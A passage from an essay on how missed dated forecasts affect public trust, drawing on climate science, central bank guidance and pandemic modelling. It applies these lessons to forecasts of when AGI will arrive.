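Lauren Howe, a social psychologist, and her colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in climate scientists. They showed statements about sea level to a representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) gives the wording. One group read only the most likely figure, a rise of about 4 feet over the next hundred years. A second group also read a worst case. A third read the most likely figure with both a best and a worst case, a rise of as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. The share reporting high trust in scientists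 was 7.9 percentage points higher in the third group than in the first. Adding the worst case alone did not raise trust.

Half the respondents then read another sentence warning that storm surges could make the impacts worse "in unpredictable ways". This warning eliminated the gain, and the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower among people who read it than among those who had seen only the single figure. The findings held regardless of education or party.

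The group that saw only a worst case matters because dated warnings often reach the public in that form. "As early as 2016" gives only the earliest date in a range, so listeners have to guess the latest.

Howe's experiment tests a range of outcomes, which Jenkins and colleagues had not done in their disaster experiments. But Howe's respondents never learned how far the sea rose, so the experiment can't test the fourth premise of the argument about AI dates, that giving a range reduces the loss of trust when a forecast turns out wrong. It bears instead on the fifth premise. A forecaster who gives a range need not lose trust when making the forecast, and may even gain some.

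In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe points out that people who hear a forecast high of 67°F already expect the actual high to be near that. People may also read exact AI dates as approximate, which would weaken the fourth premise.

The storm surge result is awkward for AI forecasters. "Between 2028 and 2045" is a range with two ends, like 1 foot to 7 feet. A forecaster who adds that AGI may never arrive, and that nobody agrees on what it is, gives a more honest forecast, but one that sounds more like the storm surge sentence, which cancelled the gain in trust. That sentence concerned damage rather than timing, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the most candid forecast may not be the most trusted.

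Joslyn and LeClerc, who designed the road-salting game, also ran two experiments on climate projections. People trusted the projections more when they included uncertainty estimates. Howe's team asked about trust in the scientists rather than in the information.

### The Himalayan glaciers and 2035

One paragraph of a 2007 IPCC report of more than 900 pages contained an embarrassing mistake about when Himalayan glaciers would disappear. As quoted in Raloff's *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error*, the IPCC wrote that the glaciers were receding faster than any others and that, if the present rate continued, the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" was very high.

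The 2035 date astonished people who knew the glaciers, some of which are hundreds of metres thick. The Independent reported that it implied melting about 25 times faster than expected. According to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate scepticism, the IPCC's only source was an old report in the magazine *New Scientist*. That report relied on a comment that the person who made it has since called speculative.

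On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) conceded that the estimates of how fast the glaciers were melting and when they would disappear were poorly substantiated, and that the drafters had not properly applied its standards of evidence. It stood by its broader conclusion that glacier loss would speed up during the century and reduce water supplies, but did not offer a new date.

Many people probably first heard of the 2035 date when newspapers reported that it was wrong. People usually worry that a predicted date will pass without the event happening, but specialists discredited this one by examining the reasoning behind it, and 2035 is still years away. The original sentence included a condition and a probability, which most AI headlines lack, but nobody had evidence for either the probability or the year. An AI forecaster could lose credibility in the same way, long before the predicted date.

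### An Arctic summer without ice

Predictions of an ice-free Arctic have passed their dates without coming true. Scientists usually count the ocean as ice-free when ice covers less than 1 million square kilometres. In 2012 Wieslaw Maslowski of the US Naval Postgraduate School and his colleagues published a paper comparing several ways of predicting when that would first happen in summer. One method extended the recent trend. The Arctic had held less than 9,000 cubic kilometres of ice in late 2007, and at the rate it was shrinking, the ocean would be nearly ice-free in summer by "2016 ± 3 years". This implies a loss of roughly 1,000 cubic kilometres a year and assumes that the process does not change.

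Pidcock (2013), in *Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years' time?*, examined how the estimate was reported. A blog post on the *Guardian* website carried the headline "US Navy predicts summer ice free Arctic by 2016" and gave the impression that the date came from a sophisticated new computer model. Maslowski told Pidcock that his team had not yet used the new model for this purpose and that the date was not a Navy prediction. Mark Serreze of the US National Snow and Ice Data Center thought 2016 extremely unlikely, and most climate models projected that ice-free summers were decades away.

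In a December 2009 speech, former US vice president Al Gore gave an even more exact forecast, citing Maslowski for a 75% chance that the whole polar ice cap could be gone during some summer months within five to seven years. Maslowski said the next day that it was unclear where the figure came from and that he would never estimate a likelihood so exactly. Gore's office explained that Maslowski had once used it as a "ballpark figure" in conversation. A Facebook post circulating in 2021 used the forecast against Gore, claiming he had said that the North Pole *will* be ice-free in summer by 2013. Putterman (2021), in *Fact-checking claims that Al Gore said all Arctic ice will be gone*, rated the post "Mostly True", although the speech had implied 2014 to 2016 and had left a one-in-four chance that it wouldn't happen.

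Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge professor who studied sea ice, made dated forecasts himself. In June 2015 he predicted 0.98 million square kilometres of ice for that September. The actual figure was 4.6 million, as the climate scientist Ed Hawkins pointed out on the blog Climate Lab Book (2016). The next year Wadhams told the *Guardian* that the central Arctic would be ice-free within a year or two. Hawkins warned of a "real danger of 'crying wolf'", and a reader listed a dozen forecasts that the press had attributed to Wadhams since 2007. Another climate scientist, James Annan, had joked that Wadhams had predicted four of the last zero ice-free summers. The failed forecasts had damaged Wadhams's standing with colleagues, who kept count, but newspapers were still printing new ones. That fits the laboratory finding that people seldom check advisers when checking takes effort.

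The Arctic Ocean still has ice in summer. The National Snow and Ice Data Center's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026) puts this year's minimum at 4.60 million square kilometres, on 12 September. Even if the ocean clears next summer, the 2016 estimate will have been 11 years out. On Yaniv and Foster's measure of error, the bare year scores 11 and Maslowski's full range of 2013 to 2019 scores about 1.6. The range makes the miss look far smaller, but it was wrong too, and few newspaper readers would have known that it existed. Giving an interval doesn't help much if the interval is too narrow. Carbon Brief quoted another scientist, Ted Scambos, who thought ice-free summers unlikely until 2030, "plus or minus a decade", an estimate that could still turn out to be right.

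Nobody could have justified forecasting a single year for the first ice-free summer. Hawkins cites work by Alexandra Jahn and colleagues showing that natural variability alone makes its timing uncertain by about 20 years. Heuzé and Jahn (2024), in *The first ice-free day in the Arctic Ocean could occur before 2030*, studied the first ice-free day, which should come sooner than the first ice-free month. In their simulations, that day came as early as three years after conditions like those of 2023, but in some it did not come before 2100.

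The more cautious forecasts were wrong in the other direction, because the Arctic had been losing ice faster than most of the IPCC's models predicted. These forecasts have not become a standard joke, perhaps because people find it easier to mock a predicted disaster that didn't happen than to notice one that came early.

The missed dates have also made the sea ice record harder to interpret. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, finds no significant trend in the summer minimum since 2007, so someone who remembers the forecast "ice-free by 2013" can look at the last two decades and conclude that the scientists made it all up. But the 2026 minimum is nearly 15% lower than any before 2007, and the typical minimum is now about a third lower than in the early 1980s.

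### Twelve years

In its October 2018 report, the IPCC concluded that global warming was likely to reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%.

Counted from 2018, that is 12 to 34 years. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) shows how this range became a slogan. Policymakers first turned "dangerous" climate change into a temperature limit, and scientists then turned the limit into a budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people could still emit. Dividing the remaining budget by current annual emissions gives the number of years left. Headlines took the short end of the range and gave the world 12 years to avoid catastrophe.

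Sources outside the newspapers had already begun to shorten the range. The Oxford Martin School's *Keeping global warming to 1.5°C will require drastic change* (2018), a news item from Oxford itself, quotes Myles Allen, a physicist at the university and a lead author of the IPCC report. The item gives the date as "as soon as 12 years from now, in 2030", which is accurate but leaves out the end of the range, 2052.

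Allen (2019) warned against the slogan the following April in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric*. Allen supported the young people on climate strike but complained that slogan writers were vague about whether chaos would start after 12 years or whether people had 12 years to avert it. Allen considered both readings misleading, because nothing special happens at 1.5°C and every half degree of warming matters. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) describes a related worry from *Scientific American* that sceptics will use the date against the science if 2030 comes and the world seems more or less safe.

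It is too early to know whether they will. People who took the slogan as a date for catastrophe may decide in 2030 that the scientists exaggerated, while those who took it as a deadline for action may decide that it's too late to bother. Both groups would blame the IPCC for a claim that it never made. According to Asayama and colleagues, the IPCC and most climate scientists had kept silent about the slogan and so seemed to endorse it.

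### The case for and against deadlines

Asayama and colleagues object to deadlines for several reasons. A countdown suggests sudden catastrophe, but most of the damage from climate change will probably be intermittent and gradual. When a deadline passes without catastrophe, people may treat the next warning as another false alarm. Deadlines also tempt governments to postpone them, either by letting temperatures overshoot the limit and promising to bring them down later, or by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to hold the temperature steady while emissions continue. Finally, Asayama and colleagues think the alarm appeals mostly to people who are already worried and alienates the rest. These are reasonable predictions, but the article is a commentary and contains no measurements of trust.

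In "Three years to safeguard our climate" (*Nature*, June 2017), seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked "Now what?" on the day the three years ran out. People who keep campaigning for the goals after such a deadline seem to admit that the deadline wasn't real.

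The argument for deadlines is that they attract attention. Asayama and colleagues concede that time conveys urgency to non-experts, while degrees of warming and tonnes of carbon convey little, and that the 12-year framing may have helped the youth climate movement grow. School strikes, the protest group Extinction Rebellion and the UK parliament's declaration of a climate emergency all followed the 2018 report. The economist Gernot Wagner (2019), in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, defended the deadline, calling it "both entirely wrong, and oh so right".

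There is some evidence that forecasts get less attention when they mention uncertainty. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) studied forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned it far more often than non-scientists did. The forecasts that spread furthest therefore tend to come from the people least careful about dates, and the public may judge scientists by predictions that scientists didn't make.

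Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 such forecasts going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 had expired, and all were wrong. In *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), Fischbeck adds that many of the expired forecasts were made without any mention of uncertainty about the date.

The score of 0 out of 48 is weak evidence about climate science in general, because Rode and Fischbeck collected only predictions of apocalypse, and, as they point out, people can observe such forecasts only when they fail. Projections of temperature or sea level would need a separate count. The 48 failures also don't show that the public noticed them or trusted scientists any less. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that scientists who want people to believe big predictions should first make smaller, shorter-term ones regularly, with uncertainties stated, so that the public can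 learn how accurate the scientists are. AI forecasters could follow this more easily than most of the climate advice, because they can predict next year's benchmark scores in addition to the arrival of AGI.

### Who lost trust after Climategate

The best-documented fall in trust in climate scientists began after someone published more than a thousand stolen emails and other documents from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in November 2009. Critics said the emails showed scientists exaggerating warming and suppressing contrary research, and the affair became known as Climategate. Inquiries later exonerated the two scientists at its centre.

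*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compares surveys of Americans from late 2008 and from late December 2009 to early January 2010, just after the Climategate story broke. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by 9 percentage points, to 74%. More people still trusted scientists than television weather reporters (56%) or Al Gore (47%).

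This is weak evidence about missed dates. The second survey ended about two weeks before the IPCC withdrew the 2035 date, and the emails raised doubts about scientists' honesty more than about their forecasts. Leiserowitz and colleagues also mention other changes since 2008, including the recession, a new president and a steep drop in climate news coverage. Other polls had found belief in global warming falling months before the emails appeared.

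In the survey, about a quarter of Americans had followed the story at least a little, and 53% of them said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists. The share was 80% among conservatives who had followed it and 9% among liberals. Political ideology and party together accounted for 37% of the variation in lost trust, while age, sex, income, education and race accounted for about 1%. People's broader worldviews predicted even more, especially individualism, which tends to go with opposition to climate regulation. The researchers compare the emails to a Rorschach test, in which people's interpretations of an inkblot mainly reveal their own minds.

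People may respond differently to a missed date, which is less open to interpretation than a collection of emails. But political opponents can still choose which missed dates to keep bringing up, as the posts about Gore show. If politics explains most of the loss of trust, a missed AI forecast will reduce trust most among people who already have a reason to distrust the forecasters.

The limited later evidence shows no lasting collapse in trust. In May 2011, 76% of Americans trusted scientists on global warming, slightly more than in January 2010. Between those dates, the IPCC admitted the glacier mistake, and the United Nations ordered a review of its procedures after several errors came to light. If withdrawing the date reduced trust, either the loss was too small to show up in these figures or something else made up for it. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith studied online searches,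 and The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?* discusses both the emails and the glacier error in its account of their research. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) reports that bursts of interest were short-lived and that the researchers saw no long-term change in scepticism. Both results predate the summer of 2016, so they can't show whether the failed Arctic dates did any harm.

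Stating a range doesn't necessarily protect a projection from political opposition either. A report for North Carolina projected that the sea would rise by 39 inches on part of the state's coast by 2100, with a range of 15 to 55 inches. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty on the Processing* calls this projection overly precise and describes how local conservative groups, worried about the economic damage it might do, campaigned effectively against policies based on it. The range was 40 inches wide, and a wider one probably wouldn't have satisfied them.

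## Central bank forecasts and trust in central banks

An inflation forecast can be checked after a year or two, while a sea-level projection can take a century to check. Central banks set interest rates to keep inflation near a target, and they have to act on forecasts because a change in rates takes about a year or two to have its main effect on prices. The Bank of England publishes new forecasts of inflation, economic growth and unemployment four times a year. Official statistics later show how far out they were, which gives the Bank a track record that no AI forecaster can match.

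Such a record helps distinguish bad forecasting from bad luck. After inflation surged in 2021 and 2022, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) compared the Bank's errors since 2015 with those of six other central banks. The Bank's forecasts had become much worse, but the other banks' had worsened to a similar degree. Bernanke thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable, given the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the disruption of supply chains. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), a study that followed the review, similarly finds in a formal evaluation that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate by the standard of common benchmarks.

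Doing no worse than other forecasters is a limited defence, because they may all share a fault. Bernanke acknowledged that any deficiencies in method might be common to central banks. AI forecasters who extrapolate the same trends could also all make the same mistake.

### "2024 at the earliest"

The closest parallel to a headline date for AGI comes from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which sets the cash rate, the interest rate on overnight loans between banks. Mortgage payments tend to follow it. When the pandemic arrived in March 2020, the Reserve Bank cut the rate to 0.25% and announced a condition for raising it again. The country had to be making progress towards full employment, and the Reserve Bank had to be confident that inflation would stay between 2% and 3%. Over the following year it also began to say when it expected to meet its condition. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review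 of the RBA’s Approach to Forward Guidance*, from November 2022, sets out the wording in order. ("Forward guidance" is what a central bank says about its future interest rates.)

| Date | What the Reserve Bank said about timing |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | The rate will stay where it is "for some years, but not forever" |
| November 2020 | No rise expected "for at least three years" |
| February 2021 | Conditions for a rise not expected "until 2024 at the earliest" |
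| July 2021 | In the "central scenario", no rise before 2024 |
| November 2021 | No rise until 2024 is still possible, but so is an earlier one |
| December 2021 | No date; the Board is "prepared to be patient" |
| 3 May 2022 | The rate rises by 0.25 percentage points |

The rise came 20 months before 2024 began, and another of half a point followed in June. The forecast was therefore too late, even though "2024 at the earliest" was strictly speaking a range with no upper limit.

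### The conditions people didn't hear

The Reserve Bank of Australia hedged its statements that interest rates would stay put until 2024 and attached conditions to each one, but many people took them as a promise. The bank concluded that a date is easier to understand and remember than a set of conditions, and that repeating "2024" had strongly anchored the public's expectations to that year.

The conditions were also hard to follow. Inflation had to be "sustainably" within the target range, which the Reserve Bank explained in terms of wages. In March 2021 its governor said that wage growth would probably have to stay above 3%. This became a second memorable number, and many commentators concluded that the Reserve Bank had a wage target. The extra detail made the forecast more honest but harder to understand. This was a little like Howe's sea-level experiment, where adding a sentence about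 storm surge cancelled the gain in trust.

The Reserve Bank's phrase "2024 at the earliest" described what would happen if the economy did as expected or worse. The economy did better, and the Reserve Bank had said nothing publicly about what it would do in that case. Its Board had considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but worried that this would "muddy" the message and weaken the policy. In the volcano experiment, numbers protected an expert's credibility better than words, but the Reserve Bank had used neither to tell the public about a possible early rate rise.

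The date was also hard to change because another policy depended on it. The Reserve Bank had set a target for the yield on government bonds with about three years to run, which by late 2020 meant a bond maturing in April 2024. Investors would have taken an earlier date as a sign that the Reserve Bank no longer believed in its own target. It kept the date until November 2021, when yields rose above the target and it abandoned the target. The Bank of Canada had also named a date, 2023, but in April 2021 it moved the date forward to the second half of 2022. Burgeno and Joslyn's snowfall experiments suggest that changing a forecast early damages trust less than keeping it until it proves wrong, although no known study compares how Canadians and Australians reacted. An AI company that has raised money based on a date may find it as hard to move as the Reserve Bank did.

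### The damage to the Reserve Bank

The Reserve Bank admitted that the episode had done "considerable reputational damage", because many people saw the May 2022 rise as a broken promise. This was the bank's own judgement, and it gave no survey results to support it. *The curious case of RBA forward guidance* (2022), an opinion piece from CEDA, an Australian policy research organisation, reported sharp attacks on the bank's credibility and said they had added weight to calls for an independent review.

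Australia's treasurer, Jim Chalmers, announced that review in July 2022, two months after the rise. The RBA Review (2023) was the first independent, comprehensive examination of the central bank since its current approach to monetary policy began in the 1990s, and it covered far more than one missed date. In a commentary on the review, Firstlinks, an investor newsletter, called the three-year guidance the most "universally-loathed" mistake of recent years but argued that it harmed the Reserve Bank's reputation more than the economy. Firstlinks thought the bank did more damage by keeping interest rates too high from 2016 to 2019, which it blamed for the loss of 270,000 jobs. The RBA Review criticised the Board for not debating its strategy deeply enough in those years.

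If that comparison is right, the public was angrier about a forecast it could check than about a worse error that had no date attached. The comparison is one commentator's judgement, and the two mistakes differed in other ways. For example, the guidance directly affected people's mortgage payments, while most of the people who might otherwise have had jobs in 2018 will never know it.

Professional investors seem to have been less surprised than the public. Around February 2021, just as the Reserve Bank adopted the phrase "2024 at the earliest", investors started to price in some chance of a rate rise before 2024, and they became increasingly sceptical. They followed the evidence closely enough to discount the date, which people who had only heard it could not do. AI forecasts probably reach a similarly divided audience.

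The parallel with AI is weaker for academics, because the Reserve Bank was forecasting its own decision, which made it natural to mistake the date for a promise. An academic who forecasts AGI by 2030 has not promised to deliver it. The head of an AI company is closer to the Reserve Bank's position, because the company is building the technology being forecast, so a missed date can look like a broken commitment. Still, staff at the central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand, which routinely publish forecasts of their own interest rates, told Bernanke that people treat these as forecasts and that markets sometimes disagree with them. Publishing forecasts regularly may teach people to expect revisions.

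### Why a central bank might want a firm number

A firm forecast can be useful even when nobody is sure of it. The interest rate on a three-year loan depends partly on what lenders expect overnight rates to be over that period. If a central bank can persuade them that overnight rates will stay low, three-year loans become cheaper at once, and businesses and households borrow and spend more. Adding "but we may well raise rates next year" loses some of this effect.

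The Reserve Bank believes its guidance, together with its other measures, worked in this way. Australian banks cut the rates on fixed-rate mortgages well below those on variable ones, and fixed-rate loans reached nearly 45% of new housing lending. The Reserve Bank could not separate the guidance's effect from those of the bond target and the cheap funding it gave banks. It regarded its statements as insurance against the worst outcomes, made when the outlook was dire and it had almost no room to cut rates further. It hasn't ruled out using strong guidance again, but it now prefers general statements about the near future and does not intend to publish forecasts of its own interest rates.

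Some laboratory evidence supports this argument. In *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, Rholes and Petersen (2020) had participants forecast inflation one and two periods ahead in a simulated economy, where their combined expectations affected actual inflation. Some saw a central bank's projection as a single path, and others saw the same path with a band showing the range of likely outcomes. The single path reduced disagreement and uncertainty among participants and nudged them towards forecasting rationally, but adding the band weakened many of these benefits.

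In an economy like that, people benefit from following the central bank's number partly because others will follow it too. A range makes it harder for them to settle on the same expectation. This matters for inflation because workers and businesses who expect prices to rise by 2% will set wages and prices accordingly, which helps make the forecast come true.

Public belief in a forecast matters less for AGI than it does for inflation. A firm date can change what people do, since an AI company's date might attract investment that speeds up the work, and an independent forecaster's warning might persuade a government to prepare. But public agreement on 2030 would not itself bring AGI in 2030. Forecasters who defend a bare date as a way to get people to act also depend on being believed, and may find it harder to influence anyone after the date fails. The Reserve Bank found that its guidance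 lost its power as market expectations about the outlook changed.

### Fan charts

The Bank of England spent three decades trying to show the public how uncertain its forecasts were. In 1992, by Bernanke's account, it began publishing fan charts, which show a forecast as shaded bands that widen over time. The line through the middle is the modal forecast, the single most likely path. The actual figure should fall within a narrow band around that line about 30% of the time, and within the full fan 90% of the time.

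The Bank's staff based the width of the fan on the Bank's past forecast errors. They used errors since 2004 and gave less weight to those from 2020, the first year of the pandemic. For example, if errors in inflation forecasts two years ahead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a forecast of 2% would have a 30% band from about 1.6% to 2.4% and a 90% band from about 0.4% to 3.6%.

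Members of the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, could then widen or narrow the fan if they thought the future was more or less uncertain than the past, though they rarely did. More often they made it lopsided. If they thought inflation was more likely to exceed the forecast than to fall short of it, they moved probability to the upper side, which raised the mean above the mode.

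Bernanke recommended abolishing the charts for two main reasons. First, the committee's adjustments had little or no basis in data and so conveyed "a false sense of precision". Second, hardly anyone looked at the charts. News reports rarely showed them, and the public, the media and the markets mostly paid attention to the modal forecast. Most of the journalists and market participants Bernanke interviewed thought the charts did little even to teach people that forecasts are uncertain.

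Both objections apply to AI timelines. A fan chart starts from past forecast errors, while the width of an interval for AGI comes almost entirely from judgement or from a model whose inputs are judgements. The interval can therefore be falsely precise too, especially if a forecaster gives its ends to the month. An interval also does little for a forecaster's reputation if nobody reports it, as happened with the range around the 2016 estimate for an ice-free Arctic.

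Bernanke wanted the Bank to be open about its uncertainty. His review proposed a regular section on risks, with a record of past forecast errors, an analysis of recent ones, and scenarios showing what would happen if important assumptions proved wrong. In its response, the Bank of England (2024) agreed that fan charts had not been an effective way to tell the public about risks, and promised to act on all 12 recommendations. It was less sure that scenarios could replace the charts.

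Scenarios now have a prominent place in the Bank of England's reports. In April 2026, because of the uncertainty caused by the war in Iran, the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios, according to Reuters (2026). In the mildest, inflation would peak at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year. The Bank's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again has a central projection, with inflation at about 5% by the middle of 2027, alongside one scenario with higher inflation and another with weaker demand. Inflation had already reached 3.5% in September, so the mildest scenario from April looks much too low.

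That isn't a forecasting error in the usual sense, because the Bank presented the scenario as one of several possibilities. Scenarios can explain why the future might differ from the forecast, which a band can't. But nobody can score scenarios without probabilities, and the overview of the November report gives none for its two alternatives. The report does make the Bank's ordinary errors easy to see. It plots the February, April and July projections against actual inflation, and says September's figure was 0.4 points higher than the Bank had expected in July.

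### What a band does after a miss

One of the experimenters who found that a single path steers people better has since found that an uncertainty band helps when the forecast turns out to be wrong. Michael McMahon, Ryan Rholes and two colleagues, one at the Bank of England and one at the Reserve Bank of Australia, ran the newer experiment partly because Bernanke had advised dropping fan charts. An earlier experiment by McMahon and Rholes, *Building central bank credibility*, removed the incentive to follow the crowd by having participants forecast an inflation rate that nobody's expectations could affect. The only good reason to follow the central bank was that it might be right. The newer experiment also used inflation figures that participants couldn't influence.

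In *Anchors aweigh?* (2026), McMahon, Naylor and colleagues paid British adults for accurate inflation forecasts. Participants saw 12 years of past inflation and the central bank's past forecasts, then forecast inflation for the current year and the next two. They could revise their answers after seeing the bank's own forecast for those years, shown either as single figures or as a fan chart with a 70% or 90% band. They revised again after learning the current year's inflation, which differed from the bank's forecast by a randomly assigned amount, and once more after the bank updated its forecast.

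For the last of the three years, 65% of people's forecasts were within half a percentage point of the bank's before they saw it, and 90% were afterwards. The share fell back to 65% when people learned of the bank's error. It rose to only 84% when they saw the updated forecast, so an error in one year had made people a little less willing to believe the next forecast.

People who saw single figures initially stayed about 0.03 points closer to the bank than people who saw a fan chart, a small advantage consistent with Rholes and Petersen. After the miss, the two groups were about equally far from the bank on average across all errors. But when the error was "unlucky", meaning that it took inflation away from where the bank expected it to end up, the fan chart group was closer to the bank by about 0.05 points. This gap rose to 0.12 for large unlucky errors and 0.25 for large unlucky errors in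 which inflation was too high.

The researchers call the fan chart an "insurance policy". Based on the 0.03 and 0.25 figures, using one is worthwhile if large upward misses happen more than about one time in eight, assuming a gap before the miss is no worse than one after it.

This experiment comes closer than any other to testing the fourth premise of the argument about AI dates, that missing an exact forecast reduces trust more than missing an interval. Unlike Howe's respondents, people here saw a range of outcomes and then saw that the forecast was wrong. The result supports the premise for large errors in a damaging direction, which are probably the kind the public would notice in an AI forecast.

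The fan chart study is limited evidence about trust because it measured how closely people followed the bank and didn't ask whether they trusted it. The adviser experiments of Sah and colleagues showed that these can be quite different. Once the bank had updated its forecast, the fan chart no longer made a statistically significant difference, although the researchers describe the benefit as persisting. The sample may also be smaller than the 1,600 participants given in the abstract. The method section counts 1,600 observations and has each person go through the experiment twice, which would mean about 800 people. Researchers can also make sure that people in a laboratory see the uncertainty band, but newspapers can leave it out. Another laboratory study compared different kinds of central bank projection and found that larger errors significantly reduced credibility when the projection was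 relatively complex, so a more complicated forecast doesn't necessarily protect credibility.

The width of the fan made no significant difference to this insurance effect. McMahon and colleagues infer that admitting uncertainty matters more than calibrating it exactly. That would help AI forecasters, who have no record of errors from which to calculate a width. But both widths in the experiment were correct for the simulated economy, so the experiment did not test a band that was far too narrow, which is the mistake overprecise forecasters make.

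Another part of the study helps to explain why single figures might do more damage. In it, 300 members of the public and 75 experts saw forecasts in several formats. The public found single figures easiest to understand, followed by fan charts. But a single figure contains no information about uncertainty, and only half the public realised this. The other half thought the forecast showed little uncertainty, while experts were far more likely to recognise that they couldn't tell how uncertain it was. Many people do seem to mistake precision for certainty, as the fourth premise requires.

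Fan charts also made people's own forecasts somewhat less overprecise. Participants in the main experiment had to give a range that would "almost certainly" include the true figure, and most gave one narrower than the range that had covered the middle half of past inflation figures. Seeing a fan chart widened participants' ranges by only about 5% of the width of that middle-half range.

### Anger about prices and anger about forecasts

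None of this shows what happened to trust in central banks in the real world. No known survey links their forecast errors after 2021 to public trust in them, and a fall in trust alone would not show that the errors caused it. Someone whose grocery bill has jumped has reason to be angry with the institution responsible for keeping prices stable, even if it forecast the jump perfectly. The worst forecast errors also came when prices were rising fastest, so any correlation between errors and trust would mostly reflect the effect of inflation.

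The British public may hardly have noticed the errors, if fan charts and the details of forecasts reach as few people as Bernanke's interviewees thought. Australians noticed the missed date when their mortgage payments went up. The New Daily's *RBA moves to regain public trust after interest rates advice damages reputation* (2022) reported that the Reserve Bank acknowledged public anger about rapidly rising mortgage bills in the same review that dealt with its guidance. People who had taken out large loans because of the 2024 guidance had complaints about both the guidance and the higher payments, and these would be hard to separate even in an interview.

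A survey could have better separated the effect of the missed forecast from that of higher mortgage payments by asking people whether they remembered the forecast before asking about trust. It could also have compared variable-rate borrowers with renters, or with homeowners who had paid off their mortgages. All of these groups had heard the same date, but only the borrowers had to pay more as soon as the forecast failed. If trust had fallen equally in every group, the missed forecast would be the more likely cause.

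The same confusion could arise with AI, mainly when AI arrives earlier than forecast. If 2030 passes without AGI, most people's lives will go on as before, and any anger will be about the forecast. But if AI takes over someone's occupation ten years before experts said it would, that person will have lost their job and will also have less reason to believe the experts.

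## Pandemic forecasts and trust in health experts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the public could see within weeks how a forecast of deaths had turned out, far sooner than anyone can check a forecast of AGI. Governments closed schools and businesses partly because of epidemiologists' projections, so a forecast that was too high could lead to people losing their livelihoods, and one that was too low could lead to more deaths. People also changed their behaviour in response to the forecasts, so a frightening enough forecast could prevent the deaths it predicted.

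### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Suppose that 100 people a day are dying of a disease and that deaths double every two weeks. After eight weeks, or four doublings, 1,600 people a day will be dying. But if the forecast frightens people into staying at home, and deaths halve every two weeks instead, about 6 people a day will be dying by then. (In reality, deaths take some weeks to respond.) The forecaster may have been right about what would have happened otherwise, but someone who remembers only "1,600" will think the forecast was absurd.

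An interval that allows only for uncertainty about the virus doesn't solve this, because it might run from 1,000 to 2,500 and still be far from 6. It helps to state the assumption that people carry on as before. Schroeder (2021), in *Philosophy of Medicine*, separates forecasts, which try to predict the future unconditionally, from conditional projections, which hold only if their assumptions do.

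In a pandemic, people can at least get some idea of what a warning prevented by looking at places that reacted late. No such comparison is available for AGI. If governments slow AI development because of a warning about 2030, and 2030 passes without AGI, nobody can see what would have happened if they had ignored it.

### The scenario that made the headlines

In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published projections of COVID-19 deaths under a range of government policies. The team projected that about 2.2 million people would die in the United States and more than 500,000 in the United Kingdom if governments did nothing and people didn't change their behaviour.

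The team called this scenario "unlikely", but it got the headlines, according to *How wrong were the models and why*, an essay from AIER, an American think tank critical of lockdowns. On 16 March the White House cited the 2.2 million figure when it adopted strict social distancing policies.

Both countries restricted daily life, so the scenario was never tested. People who had heard "500,000 deaths" as a prediction could say that it had failed, and its defenders could reply that the warning had worked. Neither side could prove its case from the death toll alone. The Imperial team had stated that the figure assumed no restrictions, but journalists left this out of headlines. Giving a range around the 500,000 would not have prevented the misreading, because readers would still have missed that assumption.

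### Sixty thousand deaths, then 134,475

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington produced the US death forecasts that the White House cited most. According to Dyer's *BMJ* news report *Covid-19*, the institute first forecast 90,000 deaths by 4 August 2020, cut this to 60,000 in April, and raised it to 134,475 in May, with a 95% range of 95,092 to 242,890. The last few digits of 134,475 are meaningless when the range is almost 150,000 wide, but the institute did publish the range. Recorded deaths passed 150,000 at the end of July, which was within the May range and two and a half times the April forecast.

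The modellers had a good reason for the change, since many states were lifting their lockdowns and people had begun to move around more. That makes the April figure look like a conditional projection that assumed the lockdowns would last. Schroeder writes that it "isn't entirely clear" whether the figure was a forecast or a projection. If a philosopher studying the question a year later couldn't be sure, newspaper readers were unlikely to know. Schroeder also mentions that the uncertainty around the 60,000 was very large, but it had little effect on how people remembered the number, as with the range around the 2016 Arctic estimate.

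The early intervals were also much too narrow. *Learning as We Go* (2020) compares the institute's forecasts of daily deaths with actual deaths in each state. In 51% to 76% of states, the actual number fell outside the initial model's 95% interval, so the model did about as badly as the volunteers in Yaniv and Foster's general-knowledge quiz. Updates to the model did not make its single-number forecasts more accurate.

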